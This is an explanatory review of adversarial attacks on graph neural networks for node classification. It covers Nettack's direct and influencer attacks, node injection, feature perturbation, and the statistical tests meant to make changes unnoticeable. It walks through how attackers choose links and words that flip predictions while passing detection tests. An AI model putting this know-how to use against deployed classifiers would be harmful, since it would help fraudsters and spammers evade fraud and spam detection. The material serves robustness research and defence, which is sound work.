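# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks by node injection and feature perturbation

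## Node classification on citation graphs and the ways to attack it

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between them. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. The most common task is node classification, which means predicting a class for every node. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A paper's features record the words it uses, and its class is its topic.

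An ordinary text classifier labels a paper using only that paper's words. A graph neural network also uses the words of nearby papers in the citation graph, which usually makes it more accurate. But this also means that someone who alters or adds one paper can change the label the model gives another. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) made the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They were worried about the web, where spammers and fraudsters already plant false data, but most experiments since then have used a handful of small citation graphs.

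### Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed

The usual form of the task comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, who tested their model on three graphs:

| Graph | Papers | Citation links | Classes | Words in the dictionary | Papers with a training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
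| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 60 |

The last column follows from their rule of 20 labels per class. The model gets every paper's words and every link, but only about 5% of the labels in Cora and 0.3% in Pubmed, and it has to predict the rest. Kipf and Welling treated links as undirected, so it makes no difference which paper cites which. This matters to an attacker because a new paper can become any old paper's neighbour by citing it, without needing permission.

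The features are a "bag of words", a list with one entry per dictionary word that ignores word order. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Community Detection Integrating Content and Link* (2012), an entry in Cora and Citeseer is 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 otherwise. The dictionaries hold word stems and leave out stop words and words that occur fewer than ten times. According to *Regional based query in graph active learning* (2019), Pubmed is a set of diabetes papers, and its entries are weights instead of zeros and ones. The weighting scheme, TF/IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one paper and rare in the others.

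These graphs are sparse. A Cora paper has about four neighbours on average, a Citeseer paper fewer than three.

Papers that use the same dataset name do not always use the same graph. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers, and used a variant of Cora called Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. *EvA* (2025), a later attack, also uses Cora-ML. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Cora with 2,680 papers and 302 continuous features. They also added far larger graphs because they thought results on graphs with fewer than 10,000 nodes were a poor guide to real systems. *Cross-Modality Learning on Heavily Noisy Attributed Graphs* (2026) still uses all three small graphs as benchmarks. Accuracy figures from two papers are comparable only if the dataset versions and label splits match.

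### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the standard victim in this literature. With two layers it is a single line:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

The formula reads from the inside out. X is the feature table, with one row per paper and one column per word. W₀ is a matrix of learned weights that reduces each row to a few numbers, 16 in the citation experiments. Â then replaces each paper's row with a weighted sum of that row and its neighbours' rows. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W₁, also learned, turns the 16 numbers into one score per class. The second Â mixes those scores among neighbours, and softmax converts each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ until the labelled papers get a high probability for their true class.

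The matrix Â is computed from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two papers share an edge. Kipf and Welling first link every paper to itself, so that its own words count, and then scale the entry for linked papers i and j to 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a paper's number of neighbours plus one. A link therefore carries less weight when either paper has many other links.

The prediction for a paper v depends on every paper within two steps of it. The outer Â combines the hidden numbers of v with those of its neighbours, and the inner Â has already mixed each neighbour's words with the words of that neighbour's own neighbours. As long as the weights stay fixed, rewriting a paper three steps away does not change the prediction for v. In general, a network with K layers reaches K steps. This limit no longer holds if the owner retrains the model after the manipulation, because a labelled paper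 anywhere in the graph can shift W₀ and W₁, which apply to all papers.

Mixing with neighbours helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016), whose data splits Kipf and Welling reused, describes homophily as the assumption behind graph-based learning from few labels. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measures it for each node by summing the neighbours' features with the GCN's weights, 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), and taking the similarity (for instance the cosine) between that sum and the node's own features. It uses features because an attacker does not know all the labels. A fake neighbour whose words don't fit lowers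 this similarity, and homophily defenders, models that remove or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes, rely on that effect.

Deleting Â from the formula leaves softmax(ReLU(X·W₀)·W₁), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that classifies each paper from its own words alone. In Kipf and Welling's comparison, the MLP labelled 55.1% of Cora test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5%. The figures were 46.5% and 70.3% on Citeseer, and 71.4% and 79.0% on Pubmed. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) separates the effect of the graph from that of an extra layer. In its experiments, a second layer raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9% for a network that ignores edges, and from 70.8% to 79.8% for a GCN. Most of the GCN's gain from its second layer seems to come from reaching nodes two steps away, which an attacker can also exploit.

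The MLP is a useful baseline because fake nodes and edges cannot affect its predictions; only changing the words of the paper being classified can. If an attack through the graph pushes a GCN's accuracy below the MLP's, the owner would do better to ignore the edges. To do this, the attacker has to lower the GCN's accuracy by about 26 points on Cora, but by fewer than eight on Pubmed.

### What the attacker may choose, see and change

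Zügner and colleagues distinguished the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can alter. A direct attack alters the target itself, while an influencer attack alters only other nodes. Other attackers try to lower accuracy across the whole test set instead of targeting a particular node.

An evasion attack manipulates the graph after the model is trained, when its weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack manipulates it beforehand, so that the owner trains on the altered graph. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey by Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), covers both with one formula. The attacker picks, among the permitted graphs, the graph Ĝ that maximises the loss of a model with weights θ, where θ minimises the training loss on a graph G′. In evasion, G′ is the clean graph, and in poisoning it is Ĝ itself.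 Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change to the graph also changes the weights.

An evasion attack can reduce a model's overall accuracy without changing its weights, because the attacker can alter the surroundings of many test nodes at once. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, an evasion attack with injected nodes cut the accuracy of an undefended graph attention network (a relative of the GCN with learned edge weights) from 68.0% to 56.6% over the full test set of a graph with 659,574 nodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) states that only poisoning can reduce overall performance, because evasion leaves the weights untouched, but this is too strong.

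The timing of an attack is also related to the learning setting. In transductive learning, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels, whereas in inductive learning the test nodes are added after training. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are usually used in the transductive setting. Zügner and colleagues therefore concluded that poisoning is the realistic threat, because a model that learns from the graph it has to label is retrained when that graph changes. They treated evasion as a simpler variant.

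Many later papers nevertheless tested evasion in the transductive setting, where the defender already holds a clean copy of the whole graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a defender can therefore achieve perfect robustness without learning to be robust, by storing the training graph and using it at test time in place of whatever graph arrives. The problem also occurs in practice. When they retrained earlier defences on Cora, most of the apparent gain came from self-training, in which the model learns from its own guesses on the clean, unlabelled test nodes. A sufficiently flexible network trained this way kept almost the same accuracy under severe changes to the edges, because it had memorised which features went with which guess. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection for injected nodes, since a defender who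 has seen all the genuine nodes can treat any other node as fake.

Poisoning is one alternative, but Chen and colleagues argue against it because a defender who never sees clean data has nothing to compare the poisoned graph with. They trained a GCN on Cora with entirely random labels and it still reached nearly 100% training accuracy, so a defender cannot rely on training accuracy to detect poisoning. They prefer the benchmark's inductive evasion setting, where the owner trains on trusted data and the attack comes with the new nodes. This seems the most natural setting for citation graphs, since new papers keep appearing. But a system that regularly retrains on the data it collects is still exposed to poisoning.

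Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing of its internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Papers define these terms differently. Zheng and colleagues' black-box attacker has no access to the architecture, weights or defence, but knows the whole graph and the training labels and can query the model a limited number of times. Dai and colleagues count all poisoning as black-box, since the weights do not exist yet when the attacker acts. An attacker who has the data but not the model can train a surrogate model, develop the attack on it and hope that it transfers to the victim model. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) accordingly classes the same gradient method as white-box when the attacker differentiates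 through the victim and as black-box when the attacker uses a surrogate. An attacker who can only send queries and read the answers is in a much weaker position than either, so "black-box" is ambiguous unless a paper specifies whether the attacker has the data for a surrogate or only query access.

### Changing features and adding nodes

There are two types of attack: graph modification, which changes the edges or features of existing nodes, and node injection, which adds new nodes without changing the existing ones. *JANUS* (2025) distinguishes them by the condition that modification keeps the set of nodes the same.

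Feature perturbation is the form of modification that leaves the edges in place. In symbols,

X′ = X + ΔX,

where ΔX is zero except in the rows of the attacker nodes. For 0/1 word features, each non-zero entry of ΔX adds a word to a paper or removes one. Zügner and colleagues cap the number of such flips plus the number of changed edges at a budget Δ. With continuous features a count says little, because a single entry could move any distance, so Chen and colleagues instead require that no entry of X′ differ from X by more than a small number ε.

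For injection both matrices grow. Let F be the features of the new nodes, B the edges between old nodes and new ones, and C the edges among the new nodes. Then

```
X' = | X |        A' = | A    B |
     | F |             | Bᵀ   C |
```

where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged, since the edges have no direction. The blocks X and A are the original data, unaltered. Without further limits the attacker could bury the graph in fakes, so Chen and colleagues, like the benchmark, set three: a maximum number of new nodes, a maximum number of edges for each of them, and a range for their features, which must lie between the smallest and the largest entry anywhere in X.

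Node injection leaves A intact inside A′ but weakens its influence. The GCN weights each link using the degrees of the two nodes it connects, so every injected neighbour adds its own signal and also raises the target's degree d, which reduces the weight of all the target's genuine links.

The main reason to study injection is that it requires less access than modification. To change an existing paper or customer profile, an attacker needs control over it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a shop, where changing the network of users means hacking servers or accounts, while opening new accounts is easy. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recent work has shifted towards injection for this reason. Modification is still a fair model of fraudsters who hijack accounts, which is the case Zügner and colleagues had in mind.

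### A worked example: averaging over neighbours

To see what these limits do, suppose a toy one-layer model gives each node a score between −1 and +1 and labels it by the plain average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. A negative average counts as an error. The target and its three neighbours all score +1.

An attacker who can alter existing nodes can change some of the four nodes' values from 1 to −1. Changing two makes the sum 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is not yet negative. Changing three makes the sum −2 and the average −0.5, so the prediction flips. An attacker who can't alter the target has to change all three neighbours.

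An attacker who can only inject nodes leaves the four +1 scores unchanged and adds neighbours that score −1. Four new nodes bring the sum to zero, and a fifth brings it to −1, for an average of −1/9. Injection therefore takes five nodes where alteration takes three, because altering a node changes a +1 to a −1 and lowers the sum by two, while injecting a node lowers it by one. Even so, adding five new papers may be far easier than gaining control of three old ones.

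If the target has one neighbour and both nodes score +1, an attacker needs three injected nodes at −1 to outweigh them. In general, a target with n neighbours takes n + 2 injected nodes, so the number needed rises directly with the target's degree. Nodes with few links are the easiest to attack, and they make up most of Cora and Citeseer.

Experiments also show that low-degree nodes are easier to attack, although the attack budget can hide this effect. Zheng and colleagues sorted test nodes by degree, dropped the 5% at each extreme and drew test sets from the lower, middle and upper thirds of the rest. The injection attack on the graph attention network mentioned above reduced its accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4% on the low-degree set, from 68.4% to 62.5% on the middle one, and from 75.8% to 75.0% on the high-degree one. Zügner and colleagues found only a slight effect. Their modification attack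 left 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours correctly classified, and 5% of those with a hundred or more. But they had allowed each target a budget of its degree plus two changes, which compensated for the larger number of changes that well-connected targets require.

The allowed feature range matters just as much. If the toy model let scores go down to −5, a single injected node would be enough, since 4 − 5 is negative. If scores could go no lower than −0.5, the attacker would need nine. A limit based on the range of the data can still be loose. In the benchmark's graph from the photo site Flickr, the raw features run from −0.90 to 269.96. If the limits were simply this minimum and maximum, one extreme value somewhere in the graph would allow a fake node to take the value 269.96 in all 500 of its entries. Zheng and colleagues therefore first standardise the features and compress them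 with an arctangent, which changes the range for this graph to −0.47 to 1.00.

The limit on edges per node matters because of the GCN's weights, which the plain average leaves out. In the same example, the target has three neighbours, each of those also has three neighbours, and every score is weighted by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). A fake node whose only edge goes to the target has d = 2, against 4 for a genuine neighbour, so it counts for more, and three such nodes flip the prediction, compared with five under the plain average. A fake node with eight edges has d = 9 and counts for less, so six are needed. But those six can flip eight such targets at once, provided no two are linked or share a genuine neighbour, whereas flipping all eight with single-edge fakes would take 24.

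## The first direct and influencer attacks, 2018

In the toy example, the attacker knew every node's score and only had to count. On a real citation graph, an attacker has thousands of words and possible links to choose from, and the owner may retrain the model after the changes are made. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack for this situation in 2018. The algorithm alters existing papers and links but adds no nodes.

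### One target, a few attacker nodes and a budget

Nettack attacks one target node t at a time, given a set of attacker nodes and the budget Δ. It may add or delete words in the attacker nodes' rows of X, and add or delete links with at least one attacker node as an endpoint. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, while in an influencer attack, the target is not among the attacker nodes.

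On their conference poster, Zügner and colleagues gave examples from the web. Changing a website's text or buying followers for it is a direct attack. Hijacking the accounts of the target's friends or building a farm of spam links is an influencer attack.

One changed word uses up as much of the budget as one changed link. Within the budget, the attacker wants to solve this problem:

```
maximise over the permitted A', X':
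    max over c ≠ c_old of ( ln Z*[t, c] − ln Z*[t, c_old] )

where Z* = the output of the model with weights θ* on (A', X')
      θ* = the weights that minimise the training loss on (A', X')
```

Here c_old is the target's original class and Z\* holds the class probabilities after the attack. The difference is positive when the model gives another class a higher probability than c_old. As in any poisoning attack, the problem has two levels, because the model's weights depend on the graph the attacker chooses. Trying every option is infeasible. In Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers, a direct attacker with six link changes has about 7 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and each would require training a model.

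### A linear stand-in for the GCN

Zügner and colleagues made the problem tractable by attacking a surrogate model, which is a GCN without the ReLU. With nothing between them, the two weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix W, which has one row per word and one column per class, and the class scores become

Â²XW.

The softmax can go too, since it shifts a paper's log-probabilities by the same amount for every class and the attacker only cares about the difference between two classes. This leaves the surrogate loss

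L = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]\_{t,c} − [Â²XW]\_{t,c_old},

which is the target's margin with the sign reversed. As soon as L is above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The surrogate is trained once, on the clean graph, and W stays fixed during the search. Nettack therefore selects its changes as if for an evasion attack, although it was intended to work as a poisoning attack. In a 2019 summary, Zügner and colleagues explained that this makes the optimisation easier, and that they then tested the effect of retraining experimentally. The mathematics does not guarantee that the changes still work after retraining.

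### Choosing between a link and a word

The search is greedy. In each round, Nettack computes what L would be after each permitted link or word change, makes the change that gives the highest value, and repeats from the altered graph until it has used up the budget. A greedy search can miss two changes that achieve little separately but a lot together.

For words, the calculation is short. With the rival class c held fixed, L is linear in X, so its gradient for word i in attacker node u is

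∂L/∂X\_{ui} = [Â²]\_{tu} · ( W\_{ic} − W\_{i,c_old} ).

The first factor is the weight with which u's words reach the target. The second is how much more word i counts towards the rival class than towards the true one. If the product is positive, adding the word helps the attacker, and if it is negative, deleting the word does. Because of the linearity, flipping the entry changes the loss for that rival class by exactly the size of the gradient. If a different wrong class overtakes c, the attacker gains even more. The two factors are independent, so the most damaging word to add is the same for every attacker node, apart from words that a node already has or may not receive, and the best node to add it to is the one with the greatest weight.

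Links are harder to score because a new link changes the degrees of two nodes, and through them many entries of Â, so L is not linear in A. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient for each link against the true change in L and found that the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. Nettack therefore computes the true change. This is fast enough to be practical because only papers within two steps affect the target, and the researchers derived a formula that updates any entry of Â² in constant time after one link changes.

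On Cora-ML, changing links raised the surrogate loss faster than changing words. A direct attack that could do both needed about three changes to make the surrogate misclassify the target node.

### How influence falls with distance

Influencer attacks need more changes than direct ones because of the weight [Â²]\_{tu}, which sums over all two-step walks from u to t, counting a self-loop as a step.

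In this example, the target has three neighbours and every other node has two. Counting self-loops, the target has d = 4 and every other node has d = 3. A link between the target and a neighbour has weight 1/√(4·3) = 0.289, and a link between two other nodes has weight 1/3. The self-loop has weight 1/4 at the target and 1/3 at every other node. There are no other paths.

| Whose words | Ways to reach the target in two steps | Weight |
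|---|---|---|
| The target's own | stay twice, or go out to one of three neighbours and back: (1/4)² + 3 · 1/12 | 0.3125 |
| A neighbour's | stay and then move, or move and then stay: 0.289 · (1/3 + 1/4) | 0.168 |
| A node two steps away | move twice: 1/3 · 0.289 | 0.096 |

A word in the target itself counts 1.9 times as much as the same word in a neighbour, and 3.2 times as much as in a node two steps away. Suppose the surrogate's score for the correct class is 1.5 higher than for the wrong class, and the attacker has a supply of words whose weights are each 2 higher for the wrong class than for the correct one. Each such word added to the target shifts the difference in scores by 0.625, so three are enough. The attacker needs five in a single neighbour, or eight in a node two steps away. In practice the gap is wider, because the attacker uses the most effective words first and each later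 word shifts the scores less.

The same arithmetic shows why adding links is so effective. Suppose the attacker links the target to a paper that had two neighbours. That paper's words now reach the target with weight 0.101, and those of its two neighbours with weight 0.065 each. The link uses as much of the attacker's budget as changing one word, but it brings in the full vocabulary of three papers with a combined weight of 0.23. It also reduces the weight of each genuine neighbour from 0.168 to 0.138, because it raises the target's degree.

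The new neighbour's degree also matters. Its own words reach the target with weight 0.138 if it had one neighbour before, and 0.023 if it had twenty. Consistent with this, *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect attacked graphs, found that on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, Nettack tends to link the target to papers with few links. On a denser graph of political blogs, where nodes with few links are scarce, it more often increases the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes. The journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), also reports regular patterns in the changes and presents them as a first step towards detecting attacks.

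### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues allowed only changes that pass two statistical tests, one for links and one for words. With images, an attacker can limit how much each pixel changes, and a person can check the result by eye, but neither method works for a large graph encoded as zeros and ones.

The test for links concerns the degree distribution, which says how many nodes have one neighbour, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, with the number of nodes of degree d proportional to d^(−α). The test estimates α three times: for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the two lists of degrees pooled together. The estimate is

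α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ),

where d_min is the smallest degree that the test considers and n is the number of nodes that reach it. It then computes how well each list fits its own power law,

ℓ = n·log α + n·α·log d_min − (α + 1)·Σ log dᵢ,

and compares two separate laws with one common law:

Λ = 2·( ℓ_original + ℓ_altered − ℓ_pooled ).

(The 2018 conference paper has a plus sign before the last term of ℓ. The project page at the Technical University of Munich corrects it to a minus and notes that the code has the right sign.)

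If the two graphs are the same, Λ is zero. Nettack rejects any link change that would raise Λ to about 0.004 or more. Zügner and colleagues chose this cut-off so that two lists of degrees drawn independently from one power law would fail the test 95% of the time. They argued that someone looking for manipulation would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real case.

The limit on Λ is looser than it sounds. The attacked graph is the original with a handful of links changed, not an independent draw, so Λ starts at zero and is unlikely to move far. The limit does have some effect, since Λ climbed steadily without it, but it still allows extensive changes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that repeatedly picking two links and swapping their endpoints can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree. Such a graph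 would pass with Λ = 0 even though hardly any of the original citations were left.

The test for words looks at which words have appeared together. Deleting a word is always allowed, because it creates no new combination. To decide whether word i may be added to paper u, the test builds a second graph in which the nodes are words and a link joins two words that share at least one paper. It then imagines a walker who starts at a random word of u and takes one random step. The chance of arriving at i is

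p(i) = (1/|S|) · Σ over j in S of Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ,

where S is the set of words originally in u, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have appeared together and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of different words that j has appeared with. Word i passes if p(i) is more than half of the highest value possible, which is the value for a word that has appeared with every word in S.

For example, a paper might contain three words that have appeared with 1,000, 100 and 50 other words. They contribute 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02 to the sum, so the maximum is 0.031 and a candidate has to exceed 0.0155. A candidate that has appeared only with the third word passes with 0.02, while one that has appeared only with the first two fails with 0.011. Appearing with a common word adds little to the sum because nearly every word has done so.

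Without the test, the words that Nettack changed most often in Cora papers on neural networks included "efforts", "averages", "accomplished" and "david", which did not occur in that class at all. In papers on probabilistic models, they included "chemical" and "robots". A reader might well notice "david" in an abstract on neural networks. With the test, the top words for neural networks were "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which already occurred in the class 25, 38 and 28 times. These words belong to a neighbouring topic, so they can shift the prediction towards it without looking out of place. However, the test compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so two added words may never have appeared together before, and it does not check whether the abstract still makes sense.

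Both tests also fail to show whether the target still belongs to its original class after the attack. Gosch and colleagues studied this on artificial graphs with two classes and about as many links per node as Cora. Because they generated the graphs themselves, they could compute the best possible classifier and see when an attack changed its prediction. In one setting, where features alone gave 68.4% accuracy and features plus links gave 91.7%, adding one link to a node of the other class changed the prediction for 9.1% of targets, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. With Nettack's budget, the target's degree plus two, the prediction changed for 99.4% of targets. With the same budget but features informative enough to make the links almost unnecessary, it changed for 9.1%.

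Adding false citations to a real paper does not change its topic, so the model's owner still gets a wrong label. But the artificial graphs suggest that a budget this large can defeat any classifier that relies on links, however well designed. Near-total success at that budget is therefore weak evidence of a flaw specific to GCNs, and success with one or two changes is better evidence.

### The experiment

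Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, on the largest connected part of Citeseer and on Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. In each of five random splits, they used the labels of 10% of the nodes for training and those of another 10% only to decide when to stop training, and hid the labels of the remaining 80%.

For each split, they trained the surrogate and selected 40 targets from the test nodes it classified correctly: the 10 with the largest margin (the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class), the 10 with the smallest margin, and 20 chosen at random. Each target had a budget of its degree plus two. For the influencer attack, they randomly chose five nodes from the target's neighbourhood as attackers.

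They attacked each target separately, in its own copy of the graph. After each attack they retrained the GCN on the altered copy ten times and counted how often it still classified the target correctly. They compared Nettack with two simpler direct attacks. One follows the gradient of the loss. The other adds links from the target to random nodes of other classes. The shares of targets that the GCN classified correctly were:

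| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack succeeded almost every time, even though the GCN was trained on the altered graph. The linear surrogate was evidently close enough to the GCN for the attack to carry over. On the two citation graphs, the plain gradient attack did nearly as well, so scoring links exactly mattered much less there than on Polblogs.

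The influencer attack was far weaker. On all three graphs it did less damage than random links attached directly to the target, although Nettack had optimised every one of its changes. Access to the target was worth more than a clever choice of changes. The gap is largest on Polblogs, where a blog has 27 neighbours on average. Five influencers are then a small part of the neighbourhood, while the random attack can spend a budget of about 29 links on an average target. (The 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues puts the influencer figure on Cora-ML at 0.64 instead of 0.67, which does not affect the comparison with the direct attack.)

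The attacks also worked against other types of model that the attacker had not used to plan the changes. Zügner and colleagues retrained a Column Network, another neural network for graphs, and DeepWalk, a method that learns from links alone. According to their poster, the direct attack on Cora-ML reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 0.82 to 0.17 for the Column Network and from 0.84 to 0.02 for DeepWalk.

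An influencer attack can succeed much more often under looser rules. Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, changed only the features of a single node up to two steps from the target, leaving all links alone, and reported 99% success on two datasets. His method, PoisonProbe, searches for the smallest feature change that makes the model assign the target a chosen wrong class. It picks the node to alter by estimating how much of that node's signal reaches the target. A node two steps away scores higher if it connects to the target through more of the target's neighbours and those neighbours have few other links. With a randomly chosen node, success was still at least 92%.

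Takahashi set no fixed budget and let each feature take any value between 0 and 1. Nettack adds or deletes whole words, up to a set number, whereas PoisonProbe can change hundreds of entries by a fraction each. Such changes are hard to turn back into an abstract someone could write. PoisonProbe also computes its gradients through the trained model, while Nettack's changes had to survive retraining. The 99% result therefore shows that the signal from two steps away is strong enough to flip a GCN's prediction, but not that someone who controls one real paper could do it.

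### With only part of the graph

All of these figures come from attacks in which the attacker knows the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only part of Cora-ML, starting with the target's neighbours, then adding their neighbours, and so on outwards. Nettack trained its surrogate and selected its changes using only this part. The researchers then copied these changes into the full graph and trained the GCN on it.

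A direct attack still did serious damage when Nettack saw only 10% of the graph, though it needed more changes than with full knowledge. An influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and also more changes. The 10% consists of the 281 papers closest to the target. For most targets, these probably include everything within two steps, which is all that a trained two-layer GCN uses, so the attacker mainly loses training data for the surrogate. The changes in an influencer attack have smaller effects, so errors in the surrogate's weights may spoil it more easily, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

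### How the choice of targets shapes the figures

The 0.90 in the table's clean row is the GCN's accuracy on the target nodes, not on all of Cora-ML. It is below 1 because a retrained GCN sometimes disagrees with the surrogate, which had classified every target correctly. These disagreements are presumably most common among the ten targets in each forty that were chosen for their small margins.

The ten targets with the smallest margins also make a weak attack look stronger. They are the most precarious correct predictions among more than 2,200 test papers, and almost any disturbance could flip them. The ten targets with the largest margins are unusually hard to flip. Only the 20 random targets resemble the correctly classified papers as a whole, and the table does not list them separately. This hardly matters for the direct attack, which succeeded against all three groups, but it does matter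 for the influencer attack. That attack left a share of 0.67 correctly classified, so about 13 of every 40 targets came out wrong. Up to ten of these could be small-margin targets, and about four would have been wrong without any attack. The real effect on a typical paper could therefore be well below the 23-point drop from 0.90 to 0.67.

Each target had its own budget and its own copy of the graph, so the 0.01 does not mean that an attacker could bring the accuracy of the whole model down to 1%. Researchers later took up the separate problem of choosing changes that damage many predictions at once.

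Nettack's 40 targets were also chosen without regard to degree. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found that later papers usually copied this selection, which made attacks look more effective than they are. They used 50 targets: ten with the highest degree, ten with the lowest, ten with the largest margin, ten with the smallest and ten at random. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with no defence in place, attacks flipped the predictions for 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. When the attacks could change only features, the average success rate was 94.85% on low-degree nodes and 11.92% on high-degree ones.

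In 2018, Nettack's success hardly varied with the target's degree, because its budget grew with that degree. Zügner and colleagues allowed 102 changes for a target with a hundred neighbours, while Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five for every target. Even an average Cora-ML paper, with between five and six neighbours, was allowed nearly eight changes in 2018, more than its number of genuine links. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack made the GCN misclassify 33% of targets on Cora after retraining with a single link change.

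The influence weights help explain why well-connected nodes are harder to attack. If the target in the earlier example has 30 neighbours instead of three, the weight of its own words rises only from 0.31 to 0.32, while the combined weight of all the nodes around it rises from 0.79 to 2.17. If most of those nodes support the true class, the margin is much larger, but each added word still shifts it by about the same small amount.

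A fixed budget is more realistic for an attacker who has to pay for each change or risks detection with each one. If the attacker is instead limited by how conspicuous the changes are, a budget that grows with degree is more realistic, since twenty new links stand out less on a paper that already has a hundred.

Nettack still performs well on the kind of graph it was designed for. In the 2026 benchmark, it ranked first on average against undefended models on the three citation graphs, both among seven attacks that changed links and among five that changed features. It did badly on two graphs of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages tend to belong to different classes. On one, a single link change by Nettack flipped under 2% of the GCN's predictions, compared with 62% for a simple gradient attack. Nettack also scales poorly because it scores every possible link. Ngo and colleagues found that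 it took about 0.4 seconds to choose one change for one target on Cora, and about 21 minutes on a citation graph with 169,343 papers. On Cora, a defence that down-weights links between dissimilar papers reduced Nettack's success rate with one change from 33% to 7%.

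## Choosing which existing nodes to perturb, since 2020

In the influencer attack of 2018, Zügner and colleagues picked the five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood and optimised only the changes made to them. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) instead fixed the change in advance and looked for the best nodes to apply it to. Their attacker aims to lower accuracy on the whole graph rather than change the prediction for one target.

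### A few ordinary nodes and one fixed change

Ma and colleagues were thinking of social networks, where an attacker may control a few bot accounts but is unlikely to take over a celebrity's. Their attacker can therefore alter at most r nodes, none with a degree above a limit m. In the experiments, r was 1% of the graph, or 27 papers in Cora, 33 in Citeseer and 197 in Pubmed. The limit m excluded roughly the best-connected 10% or 30% of nodes.

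This is an evasion attack. The attacker can see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions, so trial and error is impossible. The attacker adds the same vector ε to the features of every chosen node. This vector represents what a subject expert might guess about which words matter. Once ε is fixed, the attacker only has to choose which nodes to perturb.

### Scoring nodes by random walks

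An attacker with access to the model could differentiate the loss with respect to each node's features, rank the nodes by their effect on the loss, and pick the highest-ranked ones. Ma and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, an attacker can get the same ranking from the graph alone.

They analysed a GCN in which each layer replaces a node's row with the unweighted mean of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Let Nⱼ be node j together with its neighbours, and let M be the matrix with Mⱼᵢ = 1/|Nⱼ| if i is in Nⱼ and 0 otherwise. M also describes a random walk in which a walker at j moves to each member of Nⱼ, including j itself, with equal probability. The entry [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ is the probability that a walker starting at j is at i after L steps.

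The derivation has three steps:

1. To first order, adding ε to node i changes the total loss by the sum over all j of aⱼ · (∂Hⱼ/∂Xᵢ) · ε. Here Hⱼ holds the class scores of node j, and aⱼ is the rate at which j's loss changes with those scores.
2. The derivative ∂Hⱼ/∂Xᵢ depends on which ReLUs are active. If every path through an L-layer network is active independently with the same probability ρ, its expected value is ρ · W · [Mᴸ]ⱼᵢ, where W is the product of the weight matrices.
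3. If labels and mistakes follow the same distribution at every node, the expected aⱼ is the same for all j. Everything except the walk then collapses into one constant C.

The result is

```
expected change in loss from altering node i  ≈  C · Σ_j [M^L]_ji
```

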